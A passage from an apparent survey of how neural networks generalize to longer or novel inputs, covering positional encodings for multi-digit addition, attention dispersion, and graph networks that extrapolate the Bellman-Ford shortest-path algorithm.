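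SCAN contains equivalents too, since "jump after walk" and "walk and jump" produce the same actions. In the random test, about four in five of the two-part commands have their reversed version in training. This overlap cannot explain the high score, though, because networks trained on only 4% of the commands, with very few reversed versions among them, still got 93% right. The length and "jump" tests have no such overlap, because equivalent commands have identical actions and so fall on the same side of the split. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) had already warned that simple models do well on parts of SCAN, and proposed a harder version in which the network must recover the command from the actions.

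The same problem can affect tests of practical skills. Pruthi and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to predict the output of short programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that often has several programs for one function. Accuracy rose substantially when the training data included other programs for the functions in the test, and only slightly when it did not. Giving the functions random names made no difference, so the model was not simply matching names to answers. Real programs differ in many ways, and Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that the equivalent programs were the only cause of the larger gain.

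### Networks with shared parts

A network's score on new combinations of commands doesn't show whether it solved them by combining what it learned about each command. Researchers can settle this by examining the network's internals if they find that the same part does the same job in different problems.

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as c = 1, b = 17, b + 19 = ?, using whole numbers from 0 to 58 that wrap around after 58. Some problems used only numbers, and others used one or two variables. They held back about 30% of number pairs in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing from training, c + 3 with c = 1 was missing too. They also never showed the network certain variables on one side of the plus sign during training. The network correctly answered 99.4% of the problems with held-back pairs and 99.6% of those with variables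 in held-back positions.

The second score alone is open to the objection about equivalence, since b + 14 always equals 14 + b. Looking inside the network resolves this objection. The first attention layer matches each variable to its number, and the second fetches the two numbers to be added and passes them to a single block, which adds them. This block receives almost the same input for b + 4 with b = 3 as for 3 + 4, so one adder handles both kinds of problem. When Exoo and colleagues isolated the adder and gave it every pair of numbers directly, it got 99.94% right, or all but about two of the 3,481 pairs.

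The network first learned to add plain numbers and later, suddenly, to look up variables. For thousands of training steps after that, it failed on every two-variable problem with b on the right because it did not reliably look up b's value. A test at that stage would have shown complete failure on one combination, even though the network could already add and look up most variables. In a second run, the network was late in learning to look up a different variable.

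Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, found a shared procedure in a transformer that learns new functions from examples in its input. A problem might state that A means red, B means blue and D means pink, and that "B S D" gives pink blue pink. The network then has to work out "A S B." It does so in three steps:

1. It describes the example by position. Pink came from the third symbol and blue from the first, so S means third, first, third.
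2. It attaches the new colors to those positions. In "A S B," the first is red and the third is blue.
3. It reads off the colors in the order third, first, third, and gets blue red blue.

None of these steps depends on the particular colors or on what S does. The network solved 94% of 2,000 new problems. To check that it used positions, Tang and colleagues swapped the position signals of two symbols inside the network. Its attention moved to the other color, as the procedure predicts, and accuracy fell to 76%. Random shuffling did not have this effect. Accuracy fell only partway because other parts of the network do the same work. A larger network trained on harder problems developed a similar procedure.

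The procedure works only if the function symbol comes second. When Tang and colleagues wrote "S A B" instead of "A S B," accuracy dropped to chance. Every problem in the original test had the function symbol in second place, so adding more problems of that kind could not have exposed the limit.

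## Adding longer numbers with transformers

The transformer that Tang and colleagues examined failed as soon as the function symbol moved. Transformers that add long numbers have a similar weakness. To write one digit of a sum, a network has to find the two digits in the same column, and in sums longer than those it trained on, those digits are in positions it never had to use.

### Large models that could not add 20 digits

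Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, trained T5, a family of pretrained language models, to add and subtract, and found that accuracy depended heavily on how the numbers were written. After 1,000 training examples, a model with 220 million weights could not add five-digit numbers written in the ordinary way, which T5 splits into irregular pieces such as "1" and "32." When each digit was followed by a label for its place, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0," the same model got nearly all 15-digit sums right.

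The labels did not make the method work on longer numbers. Models of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion weights, trained on numbers of up to 15 digits and scored zero on 20-digit numbers. Nogueira and colleagues concluded that neither larger models nor more training examples seem to produce a method of addition that works at every length.

Some of their own results make this conclusion look too strong. After training on up to 50 digits, the largest model got 98.8% of 60-digit sums right. A model trained on up to 30 digits wrote the first 23 labels of a 60-digit sum in the right order, from 10e60 down to 10e38, then jumped to 10e27 and continued correctly to the end. Its training sums had never contained a label as high as 10e38, so the failure may have had more to do with the labels than with addition. Extrapolation accuracy could also change by 20 to 40 percentage points with a different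 random draw of training sums.

### Positions that training never reached

A sum of two 20-digit numbers takes up to 63 symbols, counting the plus sign, the equals sign and a 21-digit answer, while a sum of two 100-digit numbers takes up to 303. The extra symbols cause trouble for a transformer with a learned absolute position code, a table with one vector for each position.

1. The network looks up the vector for a position and adds it to the vector for the symbol there.
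2. Attention compares these combined vectors, so its scores depend on the positions as well as the digits.
3. Training adjusts only the table entries in use. If no example has more than 63 symbols, entries 64 to 303 keep their random starting values.
4. In a 100-digit sum, more than a third of the first number, all of the second and the whole answer therefore carry random vectors.

The original transformer calculated its position codes from sine and cosine waves, so even positions beyond those in training have a code. But these codes still differ from all those used in training.

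Relative position codes use the distance between two symbols. T5 adds a learned, distance-dependent number to each attention score and uses the same number for all distances beyond a threshold. ALiBi subtracts an amount proportional to the distance. The rotary code, common in current language models, rotates the vectors that attention compares by angles proportional to their positions, so position affects the match only through the difference between the angles. FIRE applies a learned function to the distance after rescaling it to lie between 0 and 1 at any input length. With any relative code, "one place back" can mean the same thing at position 500 as at position 5.

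Addition needs more than this. Suppose both numbers have n digits and all numbers start with the units digit, as in most later experiments. When the network is about to write a digit of the answer, the matching digits are at these distances:

- second number: n places back
- first number: 2n + 1 places back

To add 20-digit numbers, the model has to look back 20 and 41 places, and for 100-digit numbers it has to look back 100 and 201. No two symbols in a 63-symbol input are 100 places apart. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) proves that a single attention head that uses only positions, with relative position encoding, extends exactly to longer inputs only if the distance it has to look back settles on a single value. In plain addition, that distance grows as the numbers get longer.

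Another approach is to train the later codes without using longer inputs. In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) gave each input random positions between 1 and 2,048, kept in increasing order. A five-symbol input might get positions 3, 118, 642, 1,507 and 1,990. They reused the tasks and lengths of the Chomsky hierarchy study, training on up to 40 symbols and testing on up to 500. Random positions raised accuracy by 12 percentage points on average. The best score rose from 62% to 95% for reversing a string, but only from 54% to 65% for binary addition, where guessing gives 50%. Untrained codes were therefore a large part of the problem in reversal, but training them helped much less with addition.

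A transformer can also work without any position code if each position receives information only from itself and earlier ones, as in most language models. For example, a head that weights every visible symbol equally gives the first symbol a weight of 1/i at position i, which reveals the position. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that one layer can recover absolute positions and that later layers can then use distances between positions.

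### Comparing the codes

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained networks of about 107 million weights on ten tasks, including addition, copying, sorting and SCAN. They compared four position encodings with no position encoding, using three random seeds for each. Most training problems had lengths of up to 20, and the test problems went up to 40. Nearly all the networks were close to perfect within the training range. On longer problems, networks without a position encoding ranked highest on average, just ahead of those with T5's relative encoding. ALiBi ranked in the middle, and the rotary and sinusoidal encodings did worst.

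These are average rankings, so the best option could still have failed on many tasks. *Position as Probability* (2025) describes extrapolation without a positional encoding as "very limited on all tasks measured." The rankings also depend on the task and the training method. In later experiments on addition alone, models with FIRE did better than models with no positional encoding.

A test input longer than those in training contains positions the network has not seen, and it also requires the network to connect symbols that are further apart. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, separated these two effects by keeping every input at 256 symbols. They trained networks to copy ten symbols after a delay of 15 to 25 places, then tested them at other delays. All the networks were accurate at the training delays. At other delays accuracy fell, most with rotary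 position encoding and least with no position encoding. New positions cannot explain the drop, because the networks had seen all 256 positions in training. They had also seen pairs of symbols at every distance up to 255, though they had never had to copy across most of those distances. This is better evidence than an ordinary length test provides that a network had learned to copy at particular distances rather than to find the source wherever it was.

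### A code for each digit's place in its number

McLeish and colleagues suspected that transformers had more trouble lining up digits than adding them. Their Abacus embeddings mark each digit's place within its own number. The units digits of both numbers and of the answer share one code, the tens digits share the next, and so on. In training, the codes start from a random value between 1 and 100, so a three-digit number might get codes 37, 38 and 39. Training on numbers of up to 20 digits therefore covers codes up to 119. In testing, the codes start from 1.

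The networks trained for one day on a single graphics processor, using 20 million sums. A standard transformer with Abacus embeddings averaged 92.9% accuracy on sums beyond the training range, with numbers of up to 100 digits. A version that applied a block of layers repeatedly and fed the input back in at each layer averaged 99.1%.

The length of the numbers the networks could add depended on the range of trained codes. When McLeish and colleagues let the starting value go up to 101, the highest trained code was 120, and five networks all scored at least 95% on 120-digit sums. With smaller ranges of starting values, the networks could not add numbers as long. A failure beyond the last trained code is therefore no evidence that the network lacks a general procedure. Abacus embeddings are a kind of absolute code, and they work on longer numbers as long as training has covered the codes. *Transformers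 Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* therefore goes too far in stating that any model that encodes absolute position is structurally unable to handle longer sequences.

Cho, Cha and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method in *Position Coupling* (2024). Over eight runs, their networks trained on numbers of up to 30 digits had a median accuracy above 95% at 200 digits. From each run, they chose the version with the lowest loss on 200-digit validation sums. This favors versions that extrapolate, although they used no 200-digit sums to adjust the weights.

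### What the rescue shows

Trained on the same kind of problems, the old networks failed and the new ones succeeded, so the old failure did not prove that transformers cannot learn to add at new lengths. But the new code both ensures that training covers the codes needed for long numbers and gives matching digits the same code. Comparing it with other codes separates these two effects.

| Position code | Trained for the test length | Same code within a column | Result on long sums |
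|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned absolute code | No | No | Fails |
| Absolute code with a random start | Yes | No | Fails |
| Abacus, beyond its last trained code | No | Yes | Fails |
| Abacus, within its trained codes | Yes | Yes | Up to 99% at 100 digits |

Cho and colleagues ran the random-start code as a control. It trained every position but did not link matching digits, and it was not clearly better than no code. Training every position was therefore necessary but not enough.

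Once a network can line up the digits, it has little of the algorithm left to learn. A column has two digits and perhaps an incoming carry, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and training on millions of sums covers them all. If the network writes the units digit first, it does not need to remember the carry, because it can work it out from the previous column. That column produced a carry exactly when its answer digit is smaller than the sum of the two digits above it. For 7 + 8 with no incoming carry, the answer digit is 5, which is less than 15. The network therefore needs only two neighboring columns to find the next digit, however long the number is. Cho and colleagues built a one-layer transformer by hand that adds this way, and they found similar attention patterns in a trained network.

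The 99% score is thus good evidence that the network learned to add a column and pass on the carry, but not that it discovered which digits belong in the same column, because the position code supplied that information. The execution traces similarly supplied the school method to the Neural Programmer-Interpreter. *Position as Probability* makes a similar criticism, calling such aids "hand-crafted supervision" and reporting that performance collapses when the pattern of markers changes. The test also used random sums, 100 for each pair of lengths, which would rarely have exposed the kind of trouble with long carries that Price and colleagues found in the Neural GPU.

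Two other experiments support the idea that alignment was the main obstacle. In one, McLeish and colleagues replaced addition with a task that required no arithmetic. The network received two strings of bits containing a single 1 and had to copy the 1 to the same place in an output as long as the longer string. Networks with Abacus embeddings again handled longer strings than the others, though they often wrote one zero too many or too few.

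In the other, they trained networks to sort lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, Abacus embeddings scored 69% and FIRE 55%. When the lists grew to 30 numbers, Abacus embeddings scored only 10% and FIRE 21%. Abacus embeddings helped the networks compare longer numbers, where the place of a digit matters, but not sort longer lists.

### Ten seeds and one design

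Shortly before the Abacus results, *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) reported transformers that could add 100-digit numbers after training on up to 40 digits. The method combined FIRE with randomized positions, wrote the units digit first and put a letter before each digit. In ordinary digit order, the letters would turn 42 + 39 = 81 into a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. Like Abacus embeddings, the letters show which digits belong together. Without them, none of the four position codes tested extended to longer sums, and FIRE did poorly even at 40 digits. In a smaller experiment with 11-digit sums after training on up to 10 digits, the networks often used digits next to the ones they should have added.

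Ten runs used the same training data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. All ten had almost no training error and were perfect within the training range, but their accuracy on longer sums varied greatly. The best run got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right, while the worst, according to McLeish and colleagues' summary, scored 0% at 90 digits.

To find the source of this variation, Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained 15 more networks, combining three sets of starting weights with five orders of the training data. Both affected the results. Some starting weights did well with almost any order, while others depended heavily on it. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during a single run, so whether a network seemed to generalize could depend on when training stopped. Increasing the model's size from 25 million to 268 million weights did not make the results more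 consistent, and a model with 5 million weights reached 80% accuracy at 100 digits, better than the largest one.

Exact-match scoring exaggerates some of these differences. Apart from two runs with accuracy close to zero, more than 90% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit. The errors were about as common with a carry as without one and had no systematic pattern. If errors are independent, a network that gets 80% of 101-digit answers right is correct on about 99.8% of the digits. Such a network may be following the same procedure as the best one, with occasional errors. The two runs near zero need another explanation, and their scores on shorter sums did not predict their failure.

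A single failed run is therefore weak evidence about the design. Some later work still judges a design by its best run. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* covers nine position codes and three model sizes, and scores each combination by the greatest length that any of its five seeds reached.

The length of the training sums mattered more than the size of the model. Networks trained on numbers of up to 10 digits did not extrapolate at all. Those trained on up to 20 digits reached 25, those trained on up to 30 reached 45, and those trained on up to 40 reached 100. Researchers who stopped at 30 training digits could easily have concluded that the design could not extrapolate any further.

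### Attention that spreads out

Even a perfect position code would leave another problem. To look up one item, attention has to put nearly all its weight there. It computes a score for each item and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

weight of item i = e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score) over all items

Suppose the correct item scores 8 points higher than all the others, which have equal scores. With n items, its weight is

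e⁸ / (e⁸ + n − 1)

Since e⁸ is about 2,981, the correct item's weight is 2,981 / 3,080 ≈ 0.97 with 100 items and 2,981 / 12,980 ≈ 0.23 with 10,000. With 10,000 items, each wrong item still receives very little weight, but together they get most of it. Keeping the correct item at 0.97 among 10,000 would require a gap of about 12.6 instead of 8.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that this spreading is unavoidable under common conditions. If a transformer's inputs come from a fixed vocabulary, its attention scores stay between fixed limits. If δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, then at the usual softmax setting no item among n can have a weight above e^δ / n, which approaches zero as n grows.

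The proof does not show when this becomes a practical problem, which depends on δ. In Gemma 2B, an open-weight language model, Veličković and colleagues measured an average δ of 5.69 on a file of about 4,000 tokens. At that value, an attention head could put at most about 7% of its weight on one token in the file. But some heads had a far larger δ. The highest in this model was 14.78, at which a head could focus on one token among hundreds of thousands.

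This spreading is also gradual. With a gap of 8, the correct item's weight falls only from 0.98 to 0.91 when the input grows from 63 symbols (a 20-digit sum) to 303 symbols (a 100-digit sum). Spreading alone therefore cannot explain a collapse just beyond the training range, whereas untrained position codes can.

Veličković and colleagues trained a network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set and report one of its features. The training sets had up to 16 items. Average accuracy over ten seeds was 98.6% at 16 items, 81.3% at 256, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. Order does not matter in this task, so the network had no position codes that could have caused the decline.

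Veličković and colleagues' remedy is an adaptive temperature, which multiplies the scores by a larger factor when the weights are too spread out. This widens the gaps between scores and sharpens the attention. It raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items, and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384. Putting all the weight on the highest-scoring item would not solve the problem, because on large sets that is sometimes the wrong item. They also used the adaptive temperature while training Gemma 2B on 30 standard algorithms, and it improved results on nearly all of them.

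Spreading attention over more symbols can weaken a correct answer without making it wrong. In *Learning What's Missing*, Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2025) studied a small transformer that has to name the symbols absent from its input. They proved that if it attends equally to every symbol and separates absent symbols from present ones by a margin C at lengths 1 and 2, then, under one further condition, it separates them at every length. The guaranteed margin at length s is 2C/s, so at 20 symbols it is a tenth of C. This network has a general procedure for its fixed vocabulary, but smaller disturbances can cause errors as the input gets longer.

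### Outputs that shrink toward the average

When attention spreads over many items, its output becomes an average of them, and averages of many independent values vary less than averages of a few. With equal weights, the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so going from 16 items to 16,384 divides it by 32. The layers after attention were trained on outputs that varied widely between inputs, but on long inputs they receive outputs that barely differ from one input to another.

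*On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (Li, Boduljak and Zhou, 2025) reports this pattern in Llama 3.2 1B, a language model from Meta. With random tokens and no position encoding, the standard deviation in the first layer fell roughly as the formula predicts. It also fell clearly with real sentences and the model's normal position encoding, even though the words in a sentence are not independent.

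To address this, they added layer normalization directly after attention. It rescales each output vector to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. They tested it on finding the largest item, again with training sets of up to 16 items. The table shows average accuracy over 100 seeds, with the adaptive temperature for comparison.

| Items | No remedy | Layer normalization | Adaptive temperature | Both |
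|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| 256 | 93.7% | 94.8% | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| 1,024 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 84.0% |
| 4,096 | 44.2% | 49.2% | 54.2% | 58.9% |
| 16,384 | 20.8% | 22.6% | 27.1% | 30.4% |

At 4,096 items, the network without a remedy had lost about 55 points. Normalization alone recovered 5 of these, and both remedies together recovered about 15. On a second task, looking up a dictionary entry, normalization raised accuracy at 16,384 entries from 17.8% to 22.4%. Li and colleagues found that normalization stabilized the overall spread of the outputs, but each component still varied less as the input grew.

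The two kinds of remedy support different conclusions about what the original network had learned. In the experiments on finding the largest item, adaptive temperature leaves the trained weights unchanged, so any answers it corrects come from an ability the network already had. Layer normalization and Abacus embeddings require training a new network, which may learn something different from the old one.

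The small gains leave most of the failure unexplained, and the test itself may cause part of it. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the two largest is 1/17 in a set of 16 but only about 1/16,000 in a set of 16,384. A network that compares values with limited precision would fail on large sets even if its attention stayed sharp. Testers could check this by keeping the gap between the top two values the same at every set size.

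## Shortest paths, larger numbers and networks shaped like the algorithm

A position code that gives the same label to digits with the same place value builds one part of column addition into a transformer. Some researchers go further and choose a network whose parts correspond to the steps of a known algorithm. They have done this mostly for graph problems, where the standard task is finding shortest paths, and for arithmetic on numbers that the network receives as single values. For shortest paths, this approach has led to a proof that training on a few small graphs can produce a network that gives correct answers on graphs of every size.

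### Algorithmic alignment

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, asked why some network designs learn a task from far fewer examples than others, even when all of them could represent the solution. Their explanation is algorithmic alignment, a match between a network's parts and an algorithm's steps that leaves each part only a simple function to learn. They define it by the amount of data the parts need:

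1. Divide the network into n modules, and find functions f₁ to fₙ such that the network would solve the task if each module computed its own function.
2. Let C(fᵢ) be the sample complexity of fᵢ, the smallest number of examples from which the module learns the function to within an error ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. The network aligns with the algorithm at level M if

n × (largest C(fᵢ)) ≤ M

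A smaller M means a better match. If each of four modules needs at most 1,000 examples, M is 4,000. A single module that had to learn the whole algorithm, including its loops, could need far more.

Xu and colleagues proved that about M examples are then enough for the whole network, under three assumptions. Training must teach the modules one at a time and supply the correct intermediate results, much as execution traces do. Small changes in the data must cause only small changes in what a module learns, and the learned functions must not be too steep. In their experiments, they supplied only final answers, and better-aligned networks still learned from less data.

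One task was to find the difference in value between the most and least valuable of several treasures. A plain feedforward network, which took all the treasures as one list, got 9% of test problems right. A network that applied the same module to each treasure and added the results got 96%. When the researchers sorted the treasures by value first, the plain network got every test problem right, because it only had to subtract the first value from the last.

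The test problems came from the training distribution, so these results concern how much data a network needs, not extrapolation. A module can learn a curved function within the training range by fitting the examples closely, but its predictions beyond that range depend on how it continues the curve.

### Straight lines beyond the data

The modules are usually feedforward networks of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With a single input x, the graph of a unit's output is a line with one bend, so the graph of the output of a network with one layer of these units is straight between bends and beyond the last one.

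Suppose a network has learned x² almost perfectly from examples between −1 and 1. The curve has a slope of 2 at x = 1, so if the network's output has no bends beyond that point, it continues along the line 2x − 1. At x = 3 the network gives 5 instead of 9, and at x = 10 it gives 19 instead of 100.

Every ReLU network has finitely many bends, so its output must become straight eventually. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved how quickly this happens. For a network f, a direction v from the origin, a distance t and a further step h,

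f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β × h as t grows

The slope β depends on the direction and the training data, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The theorem assumes a two-layer ReLU network, a squared-error loss and the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealization in which the network is infinitely wide and training takes infinitely small steps.

Ordinary networks behave in much the same way. The researchers tried more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings, and followed each network's predictions outward in 5,000 random directions. In over 96% of cases, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation. These networks failed to extrapolate squares, square roots and cosines. They would almost certainly fail however well they learned the function within the training range, so the failure is very weak evidence about what they learned there. Replacing the ReLU units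 with units that square their input let two-layer networks extrapolate quadratic functions, but four-layer networks still failed because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

Linear functions are easier to extrapolate, but only if the training data cover enough directions. Examples with positive x fit both 2x and 2|x|, and a ReLU network can represent either function. Xu and colleagues proved that, under the same idealized conditions, a network trained on a linear function converges to that function everywhere as the number of examples grows, provided the examples lie in every direction from the origin. When they kept some inputs positive or held one constant during training, errors outside the training range were much larger.

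### The Bellman-Ford algorithm

Many useful algorithms are not linear. One of them is the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from a source to every node of a graph. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, and each edge has a weight, such as the length of a road. The algorithm starts with a distance of 0 for the source and infinity for all other nodes. In each round, it updates every node v from its neighbors u:

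d(v) = min over u of [d(u) + w(u, v)]

Here w(u, v) is the weight of the edge between u and v. The minimum also includes v's current distance, so a distance never increases.

In an example graph with source S and nodes A, B and C, the edges are S–A with weight 4, S–B with 1, A–B with 2, A–C with 3 and B–C with 7.

| Round | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ |
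| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

In round 2, the route through B lowers A's distance from 4 to 1 + 2 = 3. C's distance is 4 + 3 = 7 through A and 1 + 7 = 8 through B, so it becomes 7. In round 3, A's shorter distance lowers C's to 3 + 3 = 6. After k rounds, each node has the length of the shortest route with at most k edges. The number of rounds needed therefore depends on how many edges the shortest routes have, not directly on the number of nodes.

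A graph neural network has a similar structure. It stores a few numbers for each node, and in each round a small feedforward module computes a message from every neighbor. The network combines a node's incoming messages, often by adding them, and uses the result to update that node's numbers. The modules have the same weights at every node, so the network can run on a graph of any size. *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022) extends the comparison to dynamic programming in general, the family of algorithms that build a solution from solutions to smaller subproblems.

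### Taking the minimum or learning it

Suppose a graph network combines messages by taking their minimum. To reproduce Bellman-Ford, its module only has to compute d(u) + w(u, v), which is linear. If the network adds the messages instead, its modules have to produce a minimum from a sum. One way to approximate it uses exponentials and a logarithm. For C's two candidates in round 2, this gives

−log(e⁻⁷ + e⁻⁸) ≈ 6.69

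which is close to 7. If ten neighbors all offered a distance of 7, the same formula would give 4.70. Multiplying the distances by a large constant first, and dividing afterward, makes the approximation better, but the modules would still have to learn curved functions. They can fit these within the training range. Larger weights, or more neighbors, take the modules outside it, where they continue in straight lines.

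Xu and colleagues tested this prediction by training networks on 10,000 graphs with 20 to 40 nodes and edge weights from 1 to 5, then testing them on graphs with 50 to 70 nodes and weights of up to 10. Networks that took the minimum extrapolated well, and those that added did not. The choice mattered much less within the training range, so an ordinary held-out test would have shown little of this difference. They proposed that a network can extrapolate an algorithm if its design or input already contains the nonlinear steps, leaving only linear ones to learn. They call this linear algorithmic alignment, and they proved it only for the simplified case of finding the largest number of neighbors that any node has.

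Changing the input can have the same effect as changing the network. In another experiment, a graph network predicted how stars move under gravity, where force depends nonlinearly on distance. Given masses, positions and velocities, the network extrapolated poorly to heavier stars and shorter distances. It extrapolated better when the researchers also supplied the calculated gravitational term for each pair of stars. This term added no new information, but it left the modules with only linear functions to learn.

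Even a well-matched network needs varied training graphs. When the task was to find the largest number of neighbors of any node, errors were higher after training only on rings, in which every node has two neighbors, or on other graphs with little variation. For shortest paths, errors were high after training on very sparse or very dense graphs and lower after training on graphs of intermediate density. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on the extremes leads to degenerate solutions.

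*Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) describes a theorem on how a network can fit every training graph and still fail on larger ones. In a graph network with t layers, a node's output depends only on the part of the graph within t edges of it. Suppose every larger graph contains some local pattern that no training graph had. Then for any task that a network with t layers can solve, some network with at most three more layers is perfect on the training graphs and wrong by an arbitrarily large amount on all the larger ones. This is a graph version of Kripke's quus. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a network.

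### A guarantee from a few small graphs

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, identified conditions under which training rules out these bad solutions. Their smallest example is a network with one round and five adjustable numbers. It computes

a₂ × min over u of [a₁ × d(u) + c₁ × w(u, v) + b₁] + b₂

and applies a ReLU to each bracket and to the result. Many settings give exactly one Bellman-Ford round. With a₁ = c₁ = 2, b₁ = 3, a₂ = 0.5 and b₂ = −1.5, for instance, the doubling and halving cancel, as do the constants. In general, a₂a₁ and a₂c₁ must equal 1, and a₂b₁ + b₂ must equal 0. Eight graphs, each a path of one or two edges, are enough to force these conditions. If the network's errors on them are below ε/20, its answer on any graph is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the right one, plus or minus ε.

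A larger network has many more ways to fit a few small graphs. The main theorem therefore adds a penalty for every weight that is not zero. The quantity to minimize is

average error on the training graphs + η × number of nonzero weights

The training set must include certain paths of up to K + 1 edges, with chosen weights, and one other small graph. The network takes the minimum over messages in each of its L rounds, its modules have m layers each, and it learns to carry out K rounds of Bellman-Ford. The proof has four steps:

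1. A network can carry out K rounds exactly with mL + mK + K nonzero weights.
2. On the chosen graphs, a network with fewer nonzero weights makes errors that cost more than the smaller penalty saves, provided η is small enough.
3. A network whose total is within ε of the minimum, with ε smaller than η, cannot afford even one extra weight. It must therefore have exactly the minimum number, which reduces each effective round to a minimum over weighted sums of a distance and an edge weight.
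4. The training graphs force the remaining weights close to the values that Bellman-Ford needs.

If the training graphs contain N nodes that the source can reach, every answer is then within a factor of 1 ± Nε of the correct K-round distance. This holds for graphs of any size or shape with nonnegative weights, as long as the starting value representing infinity exceeds the sum of the weights. As with the recursive programs that Cai and colleagues verified, a finite check establishes correctness on infinitely many inputs. But Cai and colleagues trained on every step of the algorithm, while this network was trained only on the distances after K rounds.

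The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach such a low total. Gradient descent cannot minimize a count of nonzero weights, because the count changes in jumps, so Nerem and colleagues penalized the sum of the weights' absolute values instead. They trained networks with two rounds of messages on two rounds of Bellman-Ford. On 200 test graphs of up to 200 nodes, including small rings, complete graphs and random graphs, the average relative error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. They report that the penalized network met the theorem's conditions, so the guarantee applies to it.

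In a further test, they used random graphs in which each node had about five neighbors. They also ran each network three times in a row, feeding its output back in, to carry out six rounds of Bellman-Ford. The table gives the average relative error.

| Rounds | Penalty in training | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | No | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| Two | Yes | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
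| Six | No | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |
| Six | Yes | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |

When the networks ran for two rounds, making the graphs ten times larger hardly changed either network's error. This is probably because each answer depends only on nodes within two edges, and with about five neighbors per node, these surroundings look much the same in a graph of 1,000 nodes as in one of 100. Longer random sums are likewise not much harder, because they consist mostly of familiar short stretches. Running the networks repeatedly was more informative, because the unpenalized network's errors built up while the other network stayed accurate.

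The usual penalties on large weights pushed LSTM counters away from the exact solution. But Bellman-Ford needs only a few weights of moderate size, so a penalty that removes unnecessary weights pushes the network toward the algorithm.

In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) replaced the count of nonzero weights with a penalty that gradient descent can minimize directly, and reduced the training set to K + 1 paths. But the network must have exactly K rounds, and both the strength of the penalty and the edge weights in the training graphs grow exponentially with K. In their experiments with two and three rounds, errors were no higher on graphs of 1,024 nodes than on graphs of 64. They also proved more general results for other algorithms, including one for the knapsack problem with a limited number of items, which can be rewritten as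 a shortest-path problem. None of these results guarantees that gradient descent finds the right solution.

### Ten weights and a hidden shortcut

For networks with two-layer modules, two rounds of messages and two rounds of Bellman-Ford, the theorem's count is 2×2 + 2×2 + 2 = 10 nonzero weights. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) trained a network of this kind and looked for the connections its answers depend on. Out of 18,240 connections, it found the ten the theory predicts. Keeping only those ten gave a slightly lower error on the test graphs than the complete network (0.0545 compared with 0.0578), while removing them raised the error to about 21,871.

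The complete network was accurate on the test graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but the final ten connections did not work by themselves until about pass 3,000. In between, the network relied on a larger set of connections, which the penalty gradually trimmed. The test score hardly changed as the solution became simpler, so the change could be detected only by inspecting the network.

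He and colleagues then trained a network on two tasks at once, finding shortest distances and deciding which nodes the source can reach within two edges. The textbook method for the second task is breadth-first search, which ignores the edge weights. On test graphs much larger than those in training, the network got every reachability answer right. Inspection showed that it had not learned breadth-first search. It calculated the reachability score from its internal value for the shortest distance:

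score = 2.6463 − 0.2927 × distance

The network gives a positive score, meaning "reachable," to any node whose distance is below about 9 on its internal scale. Unreachable nodes keep their starting value of 1,000, which is far above this threshold. The rule works as long as all reachable nodes fall below the threshold, which was evidently true of the test graphs.

This heuristic scored perfectly outside the training range. He and colleagues point out that even a large out-of-distribution test set did not reveal it. More graphs of the same kind would not have helped, but the formula suggests that multiplying all the edge weights by a suitable number should. This leaves reachability unchanged but pushes reachable nodes past the threshold, so the network should begin to classify them as unreachable. As with long carries, someone has to suspect the shortcut before they can choose inputs that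 expose it.

### Arithmetic units for larger numbers

The same approach applies to larger numbers. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) introduced the NALU, a network layer with built-in arithmetic operations. *Machine Learning Enabled Scalable Performance Prediction of Scientific Codes* (2020) explains that one part of the layer uses weights of −1, 0 or 1 to subtract, ignore or add each input. A second part does the same with logarithms, which turns addition into multiplication, since log 6 + log 7 = log 42. Training has to select the inputs and the operation.

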